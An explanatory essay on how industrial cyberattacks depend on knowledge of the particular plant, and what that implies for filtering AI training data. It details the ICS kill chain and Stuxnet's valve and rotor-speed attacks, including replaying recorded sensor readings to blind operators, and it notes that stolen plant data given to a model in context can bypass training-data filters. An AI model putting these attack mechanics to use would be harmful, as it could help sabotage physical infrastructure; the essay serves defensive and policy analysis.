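# Knowledge of the target in cyberattacks, and what it means for filtering AI training data

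## How an attack on an industrial plant works, and what training-data filtering does

In a cyberattack on an industrial plant, the attacker breaks into the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves or turbines, to stop the equipment, damage it or spoil what it makes. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Such an attack requires general technique, meaning attack knowledge that applies to many systems, such as how to find flaws, steal credentials or move through a network. It also requires facts about the particular plant, including which machine does what and how the physical process behaves when disturbed.

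Some developers of AI language models now remove text on dangerous subjects from their training data so that the models never learn its content. How much this could help against cyberattacks depends on where attackers get the knowledge they need for a serious attack.

### Office networks, plant networks and the control cycle

Industrial companies typically run an office network for email, accounts and documents, and a plant network for operational technology (OT). OT is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, OT systems were once isolated and used special hardware and proprietary protocols. Companies later linked them to the office network, partly for remote access, and began to build them from ordinary computers and operating systems. NIST advises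 companies to put a buffer network with firewalls between the office and plant networks, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and to give staff separate accounts for each network.

OT components also stay in service longer than office computers, commonly 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five. Some plants run operating systems that the vendor stopped supporting long ago. A reboot that nobody in an office would notice can halt production in a plant, so engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test each software update thoroughly before they install it.

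Cary and Cebul (2020) point out in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that two factories making the same product for the same company may have very different control systems, because their floor plans, local regulations and makes of machinery differ. They regard this as a natural barrier to repeating an attack at a second site.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a set point (the value the engineers want), and an actuator such as a valve or pump changes the process accordingly. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and commands equipment in a repeating cycle. The first PLC appeared in 1968, according to *SoK*, a survey of PLC security by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024). PLCs replaced panels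 of electrical relays and let engineers change the control logic without altering the hardware. Engineers now write that logic on an ordinary computer, called the engineering workstation, and load it onto the PLC.

One pass through the cycle is called a scan. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), the PLC copies all its inputs into memory, runs its program from the first line to the last, writes the results to its outputs, handles any network messages, and starts again. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. For example, if a PLC controls the pressure in a gas pipeline and the sensor reading is below the set point, the program calculates that the pumps should push harder, the PLC sends them the command, and a later scan picks up the new pressure. If scans start to take too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault state.

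This design has two weaknesses. First, the program's output is a physical action, so even a small change to the program can directly alter the process, as *PLC-BinX* (2026) notes. Second, the PLC has no information about the pipeline beyond its inputs. If it receives a false low reading, a program running as designed will raise the pressure in a pipe that is already full.

The operators in the control room are in a similar position. They follow the process on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen or panel that shows current and past readings and lets them change set points. A database called the data historian stores readings and commands for later study. Unless someone walks out to look at the pump, the operators rely on the screen. Many hazardous plants therefore add a safety system with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a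 preset limit. Other protections, such as pressure relief valves, are purely mechanical, so an intruder cannot reach them through a network.

### The two stages of an attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) gives the standard description of an attack on such a plant. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps that lead up to a strike, and analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied it to computer intrusions in 2011. Assante and Lee judged that the 2011 version did not fit industrial attacks directly, because an attacker who gets into a plant's network cannot yet produce a chosen physical effect. They therefore described two stages, the first close to ordinary espionage and the second specific to industry.

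Stage 1 begins with planning, when the attacker gathers public information about the company, such as staff profiles, announcements and details of equipment that answers queries from the internet. The attacker then prepares by choosing a way in. This may involve building a malicious document, though a stolen password for the company's remote-access service can make that unnecessary. After the intrusion, the attacker sets up channels for sending commands in and getting data out, often several in case defenders find one. The work up to this point is much like breaking into a bank's network, though it already requires some site knowledge. Site knowledge means facts about one installation, such as its network layout, addresses, accounts, software versions and settings.

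In the last phase of Stage 1, the attacker starts to learn about the plant. This phase includes finding more machines, moving between them, capturing passwords and copying documents. Assante and Lee stress how much information about the control system and the process is stored on office networks, which are less protected. Suppliers and contractors hold more, including the project files for the control system, so an attacker can learn a lot about a plant without touching its OT. If the files have already leaked from a contractor, or the plant has left control equipment open to the internet, the attacker may be able to skip Stage 1.

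Exploring the OT network is risky for the intruder because plant equipment can be delicate. A simple search for connected devices may knock out a communication card. Cary and Cebul cite a report that defenders discovered one copy of Havex, a family of spying software, in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. The group behind Havex had collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Assante and Lee found no sign that it went on to Stage 2.

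Stage 2, which can begin months or more after Stage 1, starts with development and tuning. The attacker builds a way to produce a particular effect at a particular plant, normally working with the copied data on private machines where the defenders can't see it. This mainly takes process knowledge, meaning facts about the physical process at this plant and how its controllers keep it running. Cary and Cebul give the example of bursting a pipeline. The attacker has to know what pressure the pipe can withstand, where its controls sit on the network, which pumps serve that section, which protocol those pumps use and which safety features could prevent the burst. How the protocol works is product knowledge, meaning facts about a make of device that hold wherever it is installed, and a manual may well explain it. The other facts are specific to that pipeline.

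Next the attacker validates the design by testing it on equipment with a similar or identical configuration. This again requires knowledge of the target, since nobody can copy a configuration without knowing it. The attacker may also need to buy industrial hardware, and Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases. They say that even a crude attack that floods a system with traffic needs some testing to confirm that the system fails.

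The attacker then delivers the finished tool, installs it and sets it off. Cary and Cebul observe that a destructive attack has to manipulate the process while keeping the operators from stepping in. Blacking out the HMI screens leaves little time, because a dark screen alerts the operators. False readings give the attacker longer, but they must look normal to people who watch the process every day, and the HMI has to keep responding to their commands. The attacker therefore needs knowledge of the plant even at this last stage.

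The model rests on limited evidence. Assante and Lee illustrate it with two cases, Havex and Stuxnet, and concede that forensic evidence from industrial sites is sparse. The model also fits some attackers better than others, because Assante and Lee rate a simple denial of service as far easier than manipulating a process in a designed way. The time intruders have spent learning is at least consistent with the model for the more ambitious attacks. Cary and Cebul found that the longest preparation inside a target, among operations known by 2020, took about seven months.

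### How a language model comes to know things

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model predicts this text piece by piece, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever a prediction is off. What the model learns about grammar, chemistry or network security is spread across those weights. Further training then shapes its behaviour, for example by rewarding good answers. Finally, the developers connect the model to other software, such as web search, so that people can use it.

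Pretraining teaches a model general patterns more easily than isolated facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts, such as the results of sums, from arbitrary ones, which can't be determined from the rest of the training data. They proved that a model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text must invent answers at a certain minimum rate for arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in the data. In a follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

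*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition a model can need to learn an arbitrary fact. To test mainly whether models carry facts from one language to another, the researchers made up 2,048 facts (one was about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles) and added paraphrases of each to the pretraining text between zero and 1,000 times per language. On multiple-choice questions about facts that never appeared, the models did about as well as chance. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances, so early repetitions helped most. These were small models, with 360 million and 7 billion weights. A larger model may well need fewer repetitions, but the fact would still have to appear in its training data.

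### Removing documents before training

Pretraining data filtering makes use of this dependence by removing selected text from the data before a model first trains on it. Teaching a finished model to refuse, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in its weights, where a determined user may get at it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a filter at work, in this case for biology. The team wanted models with 6.9 billion weights that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They had another language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics, which gave a blocklist of about 6,000 entries, by EleutherAI's count. A program then searched every training document for those terms. The team kept documents with fewer than two of them, which made up over 90 percent of the total. In the full pipeline,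 the rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell the unwanted material from general biology and other text. The team dropped documents that the classifier scored above a threshold. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The classifier is needed because a word list also catches harmless text. Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless biology. In a later training phase with more specialised text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96 percent. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter more precisely by removing single tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model processes, and keeping the rest of the document. With any of these methods,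 someone must first decide which text counts as dangerous, and that often depends on who is reading it and why.

Developers differ in what they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out near-duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, but left filters aimed at individual harms for future training.

### Information that arrives while the model is in use

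Filtering training data affects only what a model stores in its weights. In use, the model also works with in-context information, which it receives from a user, a document, a search or a tool and reads along with the question. This information doesn't change the weights, but the model can reason about it immediately, without the many repetitions that pretraining may require.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the two sources of knowledge separately. They had a model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them. The closed-book version gave the models only the question, so they had to rely on their weights, while the open-book version also included the abstract. According to EleutherAI, the filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as an unfiltered model on the open-book one. The open-book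 version is easier than real use because it supplies the right passage, whereas a real search may return the wrong one or nothing.

The same distinction applies to an AI agent, a model that operates software tools over many steps. If an agent lists the machines on a network, the list it gets back is in-context information. A wiring diagram or PLC program that a human intruder has stolen and pasted in is also in-context information.

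If the hardest part of a serious attack is knowing the target, filtering training data may do little to withhold that knowledge. The settings of one plant's controllers mostly never reached the public internet, and an attacker who obtains them can give them to the model directly. Training data does contain many product manuals and texts on general technique, but defenders and engineers learn from the same material. How much a filter could achieve therefore depends on which of these kinds of knowledge attackers lack, and on how much a capable model could work out about a plant on its own.

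## What can be reasoned out and what must be observed

*ICSrange* (2019) describes a simulated attack on an industrial water tank. The intruder reaches the control system mostly by using software flaws that others have published. For the final step, emptying the tank, the intruder needs to know which register (a numbered slot in the PLC's memory) controls the tank's switch. It is register 4, and the intruder studies screenshots, network traffic and copied data before forging the command. An engineer with perfect knowledge of tanks, PLCs and protocols could not have deduced the number, because whoever set up the PLC could have picked register 140 instead.

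### Derivable and contingent facts

A fact is derivable if it follows from general principles, such as mathematics, physics and the way computers work, so someone could work it out without observing or being told anything new. A fact is contingent if it depends on how someone happened to build or set up a thing. The test is whether the fact could be true at one plant and false at another when both obey every general principle. For example, which register the tank switch uses is contingent because it can differ between plants, while the fact that water runs downhill is derivable and holds at both.

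In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) made much the same distinction. He wrote that natural phenomena have an air of "necessity" because they follow natural law, while artificial ones have an air of "contingency" because they might have been quite different in other circumstances. One of his examples is a device that counts to a thousand. It could be a notched wheel with a ratchet, a string of ten electrical switches or a set of transistors, and someone who knows only that it counts can't tell which.

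Simon also pointed out that one can predict a lot about a well-designed thing from its purpose and surroundings alone. Someone who knows only that a plant disinfects drinking water can infer that it has a way of dosing the disinfectant and probably a sensor to check the dose. They can't infer the make of the dosing pump, its network address or the alarm limit.

Some facts can be derived by reasoning but are still very hard to work out. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from no human games. It started from the rules of the game and reached superhuman play, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Everything it learned about good moves was implicit in those rules, though no human had worked it out. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere, but to forecast the weather they also need its current state, which somebody has to measure. Planning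 an attack on a plant is more like forecasting than like playing a board game, because it also requires facts about the plant that somebody has to observe.

Someone who has made a few observations can infer more from them by reasoning. An engineer who learns a pipe's diameter, wall thickness and grade of steel can estimate the pressure that would burst it without seeing a test of that pipe. A better reasoner therefore learns more from the same observations, and may need fewer of them.

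### The four layers

The knowledge used in an attack falls into four layers, which differ in whether someone could reason them out and in how many targets they apply to.

| Layer | Example | Can someone reason it out? | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | How to look for flaws in a program | Largely, with enough effort | Many kinds of system |
| Product knowledge | The network port that a protocol normally uses | No, but the vendor usually publishes it | Wherever the product is in use |
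| Site knowledge | The register that works a certain valve | No, and it is mostly unpublished | One installation |
| Process knowledge | How fast a tank fills and what stops it overflowing | Partly, given measurements of the plant | One plant |

Product knowledge is contingent, because the designers of a protocol could have chosen another port number. But the number they chose is documented, and every installation uses it unless someone changed the setting, so an attacker who has read the manual doesn't need to observe it at the target. A few vendors also supply much of the equipment. Cary and Cebul cite a market report in which ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019. They also mention a 2017 attack on an oil and gas company in the Middle East, which targeted a safety device in use at 18,000 other locations. The attackers' software would still have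 needed changes to work at any of those locations.

Product knowledge can also help an attacker learn more from what they observe at the site. Vendors supply libraries of ready-made program blocks. When an engineer copies a block into a PLC's program, it comes with a memory area that has the same layout wherever the block is used. In *PCaaD*, Green, Knowles and colleagues (2021) showed that someone who can read a PLC's memory remotely can recognise these blocks by their layout and interpret the data in them. They argue that an attacker could therefore come to understand a process without any prior knowledge of the target.

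That would replace prior reconnaissance with live reconnaissance, since the attacker still has to read the memory of that particular PLC. A standard control block also looks the same in a water company and a car factory, so an attacker who recognises it still doesn't fully know what it controls. Other parts of a PLC's memory vary from site to site. On Siemens controllers, the blocks that record the hardware configuration are unique to each installation, so Stuxnet could use them to recognise its target.

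Site knowledge includes what each identifier in a control system refers to. Each input, output and calculated value is a "point" with its own address, and engineers can give it a readable name, or "tag", such as "Valve 1". For *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) built a small water system from real industrial equipment and worked out what an attacker would need to know to flood one of its tanks undetected. They say that matching points and tags to the physical process is among the most time-consuming tasks.

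They also compared two copies of the program from one PLC. The copy on an engineer's workstation had titles and comments that linked addresses to components, such as a particular valve. The copy taken from the PLC itself had only bare addresses, and they judged it extremely difficult to analyse without further information. Both copies contained the same program, but the second had no record of what the engineers had connected to each address, which cannot be deduced from the addresses alone.

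An attacker can work out some process knowledge by reasoning but must observe the rest. Physics can be used to predict how water will behave in a tank, but only by someone who knows the size of the tank, the strength of the pump and the positions of the valves. In the water system that Green, Krotofil and Abbasi built, mechanical check valves prevented flow in certain directions. A piping diagram would show these valves, but control programs often don't include such parts, so an attacker who had read only the program could plan something physically impossible.

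*Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) assumes an attacker who has only an abstract piping diagram, because getting better information would require reconnaissance, bribes or industrial espionage. This attacker cannot reliably predict what manipulating the process will do without detailed knowledge or a simulation of it. Even long observation of normal operation may not reveal the equipment's limits. Simon remarks that a bridge in ordinary use behaves simply as a level surface, and that people learn the properties of its materials only when they overload it.

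### Secret, tacit and hard-to-find knowledge

Whether a fact is contingent depends on why it is true, not on who knows it. A default password in a public manual is contingent but not secret. A government might keep a mathematical method for breaking a cipher secret, but outsiders may discover it for themselves because it can be derived. Better reasoning, whether by people or by AI, makes secrets like this harder to keep, but it doesn't help reveal a password that someone chose at random.

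Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and his *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives riding a bicycle and recognising a face as examples. People can pick out a friend at a glance, but their description of the friend's face would usually fit millions of others. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but have to learn diagnosis at the bedside.

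Most site knowledge, such as a register number, is easy to put into words. Tacit knowledge is more common in general technique. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi observe that people often learn to investigate control systems through hands-on work in real facilities, because public sources don't cover the subject well. Experienced control room operators also have tacit knowledge, and may sense that a reading looks wrong before they can explain why.

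The sociologist Harry Collins uses "tacit" more broadly than Polanyi. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he includes "relational" tacit knowledge, which people could easily state but haven't, either because they are keeping a secret or because they don't realise that someone else needs it. Collins calls this tacit "for no deep reason". Much site knowledge is probably of this sort. A technician may know that two labels in a cabinet are swapped but never have had reason to write it down. This isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, since a colleague, or an intruder posing as one, could learn it by asking.

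Some published facts are hard to find. For example, the manual for a discontinued controller might survive only as a poor scan on an old website. A better search tool would find the manual, but no search tool would find the swapped labels, because nobody has recorded them.

Economists have long discussed knowledge of this kind. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. He thought no planning board could make good use of such facts, because they are scattered among countless people and keep changing. Statistics don't capture them either,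 because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality.

The tank's register number is a fact of Hayek's second kind, which people on the spot know but no general rule supplies. Hayek's essay explains why general expertise doesn't include such facts, but it gives no reason to think that a determined thief couldn't collect them. An attacker has a much easier job than a planning board, which would need to know the circumstances of a whole economy. The attacker needs only a limited set of facts about one plant, many of which its engineers have written down in project files.

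### How much is left to observe

Information theory makes it possible to put a number on what general knowledge leaves open. Let *T* be the unknown facts about the target. Let *G* be general knowledge in a wide sense, including science, general technique and published product knowledge. The uncertainty that remains about *T* once *G* is known is the conditional entropy:

H(T|G) = −Σ p(t|G) log₂ p(t|G)

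The sum is over every configuration *t* that is possible given *G*, and p(t|G) is the probability of *t* given *G*. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If there are *N* possible configurations, all equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N. If *G* implies the answer, only one configuration is possible and the entropy is zero.

Reasoning alone can't reduce this quantity. Any conclusion *C* drawn from *G* was already implicit in *G*, so H(T|G,C) equals H(T|G). An observation *O* of the target can reduce it and on average never increases it, though a single surprising observation may leave the observer less sure. Reading a stolen document or asking an employee counts as an observation.

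The same question arises with ciphers. In a classified memorandum, Shannon (1945), the founder of information theory, asked how much coded text an eavesdropper with unlimited time would have to intercept before only one solution remained. He called his measure of the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty "equivocation". If the eavesdropper has intercepted too little text, more than one solution fits it, and a faster computer can't determine which is correct.

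Suppose a plant has four actuators, each on its own register, and the controller has 200 registers. The first actuator could be on any of the 200, the second on any of the remaining 199, and so on. That gives 200 × 199 × 198 × 197 = 1,552,438,800 possible arrangements, or about 30.5 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. A yes/no observation has two possible outcomes, so 30 of them can distinguish at most 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, arrangements. In the worst case, the attacker therefore needs at least 31.

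General knowledge reduces the number of observations the attacker needs. If engineers by convention put the four actuators next to each other in a known order, only the position of the first is unknown. There are 197 possible positions, which is about 7.6 bits, or 8 observations. If the attacker knows that the four are adjacent but not in which order, there are 24 times as many arrangements, or 4,728, and the attacker needs 13 observations. The full convention removes about three quarters of the uncertainty, but the attacker still has to look at the plant unless the convention also fixes the starting register.

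These counts are minimums. Testing whether register 57 controls the drain valve, for example, usually rules out far fewer than half of the arrangements, so an attacker who tests registers one at a time may need hundreds of tries. But a single line in a project file could show all four assignments at once, and they take up fewer bits than a computer typically uses to store four letters. A very small amount of target-specific knowledge can therefore be decisive, and the attacker's obstacle is getting access to it.

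Conventions also have exceptions. Suppose that nine plants in ten follow the convention above, and that the tenth is equally likely to use any other arrangement. The attacker's uncertainty is then about 10.4 bits instead of 7.6, and an attacker who relies on the convention fails at one plant in ten.

Something similar seems to have happened in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers shut down a steam turbine at a combined heat and power plant. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, records failed attempts to reach some of the plant's motor drives. The attackers tried the port that web pages normally use, but these drives used a different one. CERT Polska thinks the most likely cause was incomplete reconnaissance. In one part of the network, by contrast, the attackers began their scan at the main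 control system's address, which suggests they had already identified it. In another part, they tried every address they could reach.

However, entropy describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A real person or AI model hasn't worked out everything that *G* implies, and so may be much more uncertain than H(T|G). Finzi and colleagues show that for such limited reasoners, computation alone can create usable information. They give the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting value into a long string of digits. The starting value determines every digit, but nobody without it can feasibly distinguish a good generator's output from random digits.

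Therefore, no model can get below H(T|G), but a more capable one can get closer to it by recognising conventions, combining manuals and choosing more informative observations. How much the extra capability helps depends on how orderly the target is. Finzi and colleagues give configuration files with randomly generated keys, file paths and arbitrary on/off settings as an example of data with almost nothing to learn. Most plants are more regular than that, because engineers number things in sequence and reuse what worked on the last job.

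### Hard cases

**Default passwords** are product knowledge, but whether a particular plant still uses them is site knowledge. An attacker can guess that it does and test the guess by trying to log in, so each attempt is an observation. The guess is often right. On the same day as the attack on the heat and power plant, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) lists several types of device at those farms that still had their default credentials, and notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites.

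Some of the farms' operator screens ran on computers with a default password set during installation. The attackers logged in to these without any sign of guessing. Where a computer had a different password, they tried to break it, failed, and left that machine undamaged. At those farms, changing one setting had made the password specific to a single site instead of common to many.

For **standardised plants**, an attacker can make some of the observations on a copy instead of the target. Cary and Cebul say that control systems are unique, except for pre-designed kits such as those that run swimming pools. If a vendor sells a thousand identical units, their wiring and control program are product knowledge, and an attacker can study them by buying one. The attacker would still need the target's address and password, and would have to check whether the owner had modified anything. Larger plants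 can be partly standardised. Green, Knowles and colleagues cite a study of two car assembly plants whose engineers reused the same program libraries across their controllers.

A reactor or centrifuge design reveals much of the physics of every copy. Someone who has the original drawings, or who builds a replica, can learn the target's dimensions, materials and safe operating range without going near it. The control system may still differ, as it can between two factories that make the same product, although a state that copies a reactor may well copy its controls too. An attacker can't assume either without some information about the copy.

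Nobody could deduce the contents of a target's configuration file, but once the file leaks online, anyone who downloads it can rely on what someone else observed. According to OMICRON's *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage*, an attacker in the Polish campaign obtained the configuration of a device at a manufacturing company after it had appeared on a criminal forum. If such a file were in the training data, a model might learn some site knowledge in advance, which matters for what filters should remove.

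A fact that was true last year may no longer be true, and the attacker cannot deduce whether it is. Small risks add up when an attack depends on many facts at once. If each of the 40 settings in a stolen list has an independent 2 percent chance of changing in a year, the chance that all 40 are still right after a year is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent.

Some facts about a target go out of date faster than others. Pipes and controllers may stay in place for a decade or more, while an administrator can change a password in a minute. Hayek objected to the belief that a plant more or less runs itself once it is built. He described managers making new arrangements every day in response to things they hadn't known the day before. General techniques also go out of date, for instance when a vendor fixes a flaw. But an attacker who learns a replacement technique can use it on many targets, whereas knowledge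 of one plant's new firewall is useful only at that plant.

Attackers can update ageing information by repeating their reconnaissance. At a larger heat and power plant, which attackers also tried to sabotage on 29 December, CERT Polska found traces of reconnaissance between March and July 2025 and again late in the year. It couldn't fully confirm that the same group was behind both, so the second round may have been a different group's first look rather than an update. The timing is clearer at the smaller plant, where the attackers explored the network from 18 to 25 December and connected to three of its PLCs on the last day, so their information was less than two weeks old when they used it. However, each new look at a live network gives defenders another chance to notice the attackers.

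## Stuxnet and the Natanz enrichment plant

The attackers in Poland apparently worked from incomplete reconnaissance. Whoever made Stuxnet had far better information about their target, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Copies of Stuxnet spread around the world, so outside analysts could examine the code and see which facts about the plant its makers had built into it.

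Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of control systems, was one of the first to do so. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two quite different attacks inside Stuxnet. The older one raised the gas pressure in the plant's centrifuges, and the newer one changed how fast they spun.

### Centrifuges and cascades

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form that reactors and bombs use. To raise that share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules collect nearer the wall, so pipes can draw off one stream with slightly more uranium-235 (the product) and another with slightly less (the tails).

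A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade of stages. The centrifuges within each stage work in parallel. Each stage passes its product to the next stage and its tails back to the previous one, while fresh gas enters at a feed stage partway along the cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Stage 10, the feed stage, had the most centrifuges, 24, and the stages got smaller towards both ends.

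Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. It breaks often. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, estimate that up to 10 percent fail each year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010).

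Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke, and by adding a protection system that let a cascade keep running with some machines shut off. When a sensor on a centrifuge picked up vibration, three fast valves cut that machine off from the pipes. But cutting off several machines in one stage raises the gas pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess. The original European cascades had none of these valves. Langner speculates that Iran worked out the exhaust arrangement between 2003 and 2006. If so, nobody could have learned about it from Khan's drawings.

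### The attack on the valves

The security company Symantec identified the older attack only in 2013, in a file submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu et al., 2013) traces the project back to at least November 2005, when its operators registered a server for communicating with infected computers.

This version targeted the Siemens S7-417, a large PLC. According to Langner, each S7-417 at Natanz controlled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The code placed itself between the PLC's normal program and the signals going in and out. It then waited until the cascades were running steadily, which in some cases took about a month.

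Next, it recorded the PLC's inputs for 21 seconds. During the attack it replayed this recording in a loop, so the operators' screens and the automatic alarms received normal readings. Meanwhile, it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, including every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, but left the feed stage open. In Langner's interpretation, gas kept flowing into the cascade but could no longer get out.

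*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, explains why this would do harm. The gas at the wall of an IR-1 rotor is normally at about 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760), and it turns solid at about 130 torr. One condition for ending the attack was a reading near the feed stage of five times the normal pressure, which would mean roughly 100 to 150 torr at the wall. Solid deposits there could unbalance the rotor and destroy the centrifuge. The institute estimated that each cascade could lose up to 30 centrifuges if those in the feed stage survived, and 54 if they didn't. It wasn't sure that the code closed off the cascade's outlets, but thought a brief surge of gas might do similar damage even if they stayed open.

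The exhaust valves would normally have relieved the pressure. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the valves never opened.

To do all this, the code had to contain several kinds of facts about Natanz:

- the scheme by which the plant's engineers labelled their devices, which combined the type of device, the module (a block of 18 cascades), the cascade and a device number
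- the layout, including modules numbered from A21 to A28, 15 stages in a cascade and the number of centrifuges in each stage
- the 21 pressure controllers in each cascade that could have spoiled the attack by opening a valve or raising an alarm
- what normal operation looked like, such as the expected pressures, how long cascades ran without a break, and how many of certain valves opened in two days.

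The code used the labels to check that it had reached the right plant. It read them from the project files on the engineering workstation and compared each label with the expected format and number ranges. A cascade needed at least 163 labelled centrifuge valves. The code then rated each cascade on its configuration and selected the six with the highest ratings.

Those same files give the address behind each label, so the makers of Stuxnet needed to know the naming scheme in advance but not the addresses. The code collected the addresses when it arrived, and started again whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the PLC. It therefore did part of the reconnaissance live, without human help. The code also accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges, perhaps because the plant's engineers weren't consistent or because the attackers weren't sure which one they used.

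Experts found the code very hard to interpret without facts about the site. The later versions of Stuxnet still contained much of the valve attack, but they lacked the function that built the list of devices. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) therefore reports that the code would act on 110 of 164 devices, but not what it would do to them. Langner (2011) suggested that the missing data might be part of the plant's own program. The older version showed that Stuxnet compiled this data from the labels.

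Even with the complete code, the experts disagreed about what some of the valves did. McDonald and colleagues thought a group of "auxiliary valves" controlled the flow of gas into or out of each stage or the whole cascade. Langner identified the first fifteen of them as the exhaust valves, using footage of a control-room screen at Natanz in 2010. The code showed which devices it acted on, but the analysts needed a picture of the plant to work out what those devices did.

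Someone could have worked out the approximate layout of the cascades from theory. The head of Iran's nuclear programme said on television in 2006 that they had 15 stages, and he gave other details that let scientists calculate the ideal arrangement. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compares this arrangement with the stage sizes in Stuxnet's code, which look roughly like its mirror image. The calculation put six centrifuges in the first stage and made the fifth stage the widest. In the code, counted from the corresponding end, the first stage has four centrifuges and the sixth stage is the widest. An attack on individual valves also required knowing the exact stage sizes and which end Iran's engineers counted from.

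### The attack on the speed of the rotors

The newer attack dates from 2009, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. It did not manipulate the valves. A frequency converter powers each centrifuge motor and sets its speed by changing the frequency of the electric current. Langner writes that a smaller Siemens PLC, the S7-315, controlled all the drives of one cascade at Natanz.

According to Symantec, the code first checked the types of PLC and attached communication module. It then looked for at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland. It could handle up to six groups of 31 converters, or 186 in total, enough for a cascade of 164 centrifuges. Finally, it monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (for these motors, turns per second).

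If everything matched, the code raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, it commanded the motors to slow to 2 hertz and then return to 1,064 hertz, over 50 minutes. After that, it alternated between these two sequences.

Albright and colleagues, from the institute that produced the pressure analysis, matched these numbers to the IR-1. Officials had told them that its nominal frequency was 1,064 or 1,065 hertz. At 1,065 hertz, the rotor wall moves at 334 metres per second. Wall speed is proportional to frequency, so at 1,410 hertz it would be about 442 metres per second. The rotor's aluminium tubes can withstand only about 440 to 450 metres per second. Slowing the rotor down may also break it, because it vibrates strongly each time it passes through certain critical speeds.

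The rotors may not have reached these speeds. Albright and colleagues thought that 15 minutes might be too short to reach the top speed, and that the slowdown might reduce the speed by less than 200 hertz before it ended. Langner thinks the slowdown brought the centrifuges almost to a stop. Someone with a working IR-1 could settle the question quickly by testing it.

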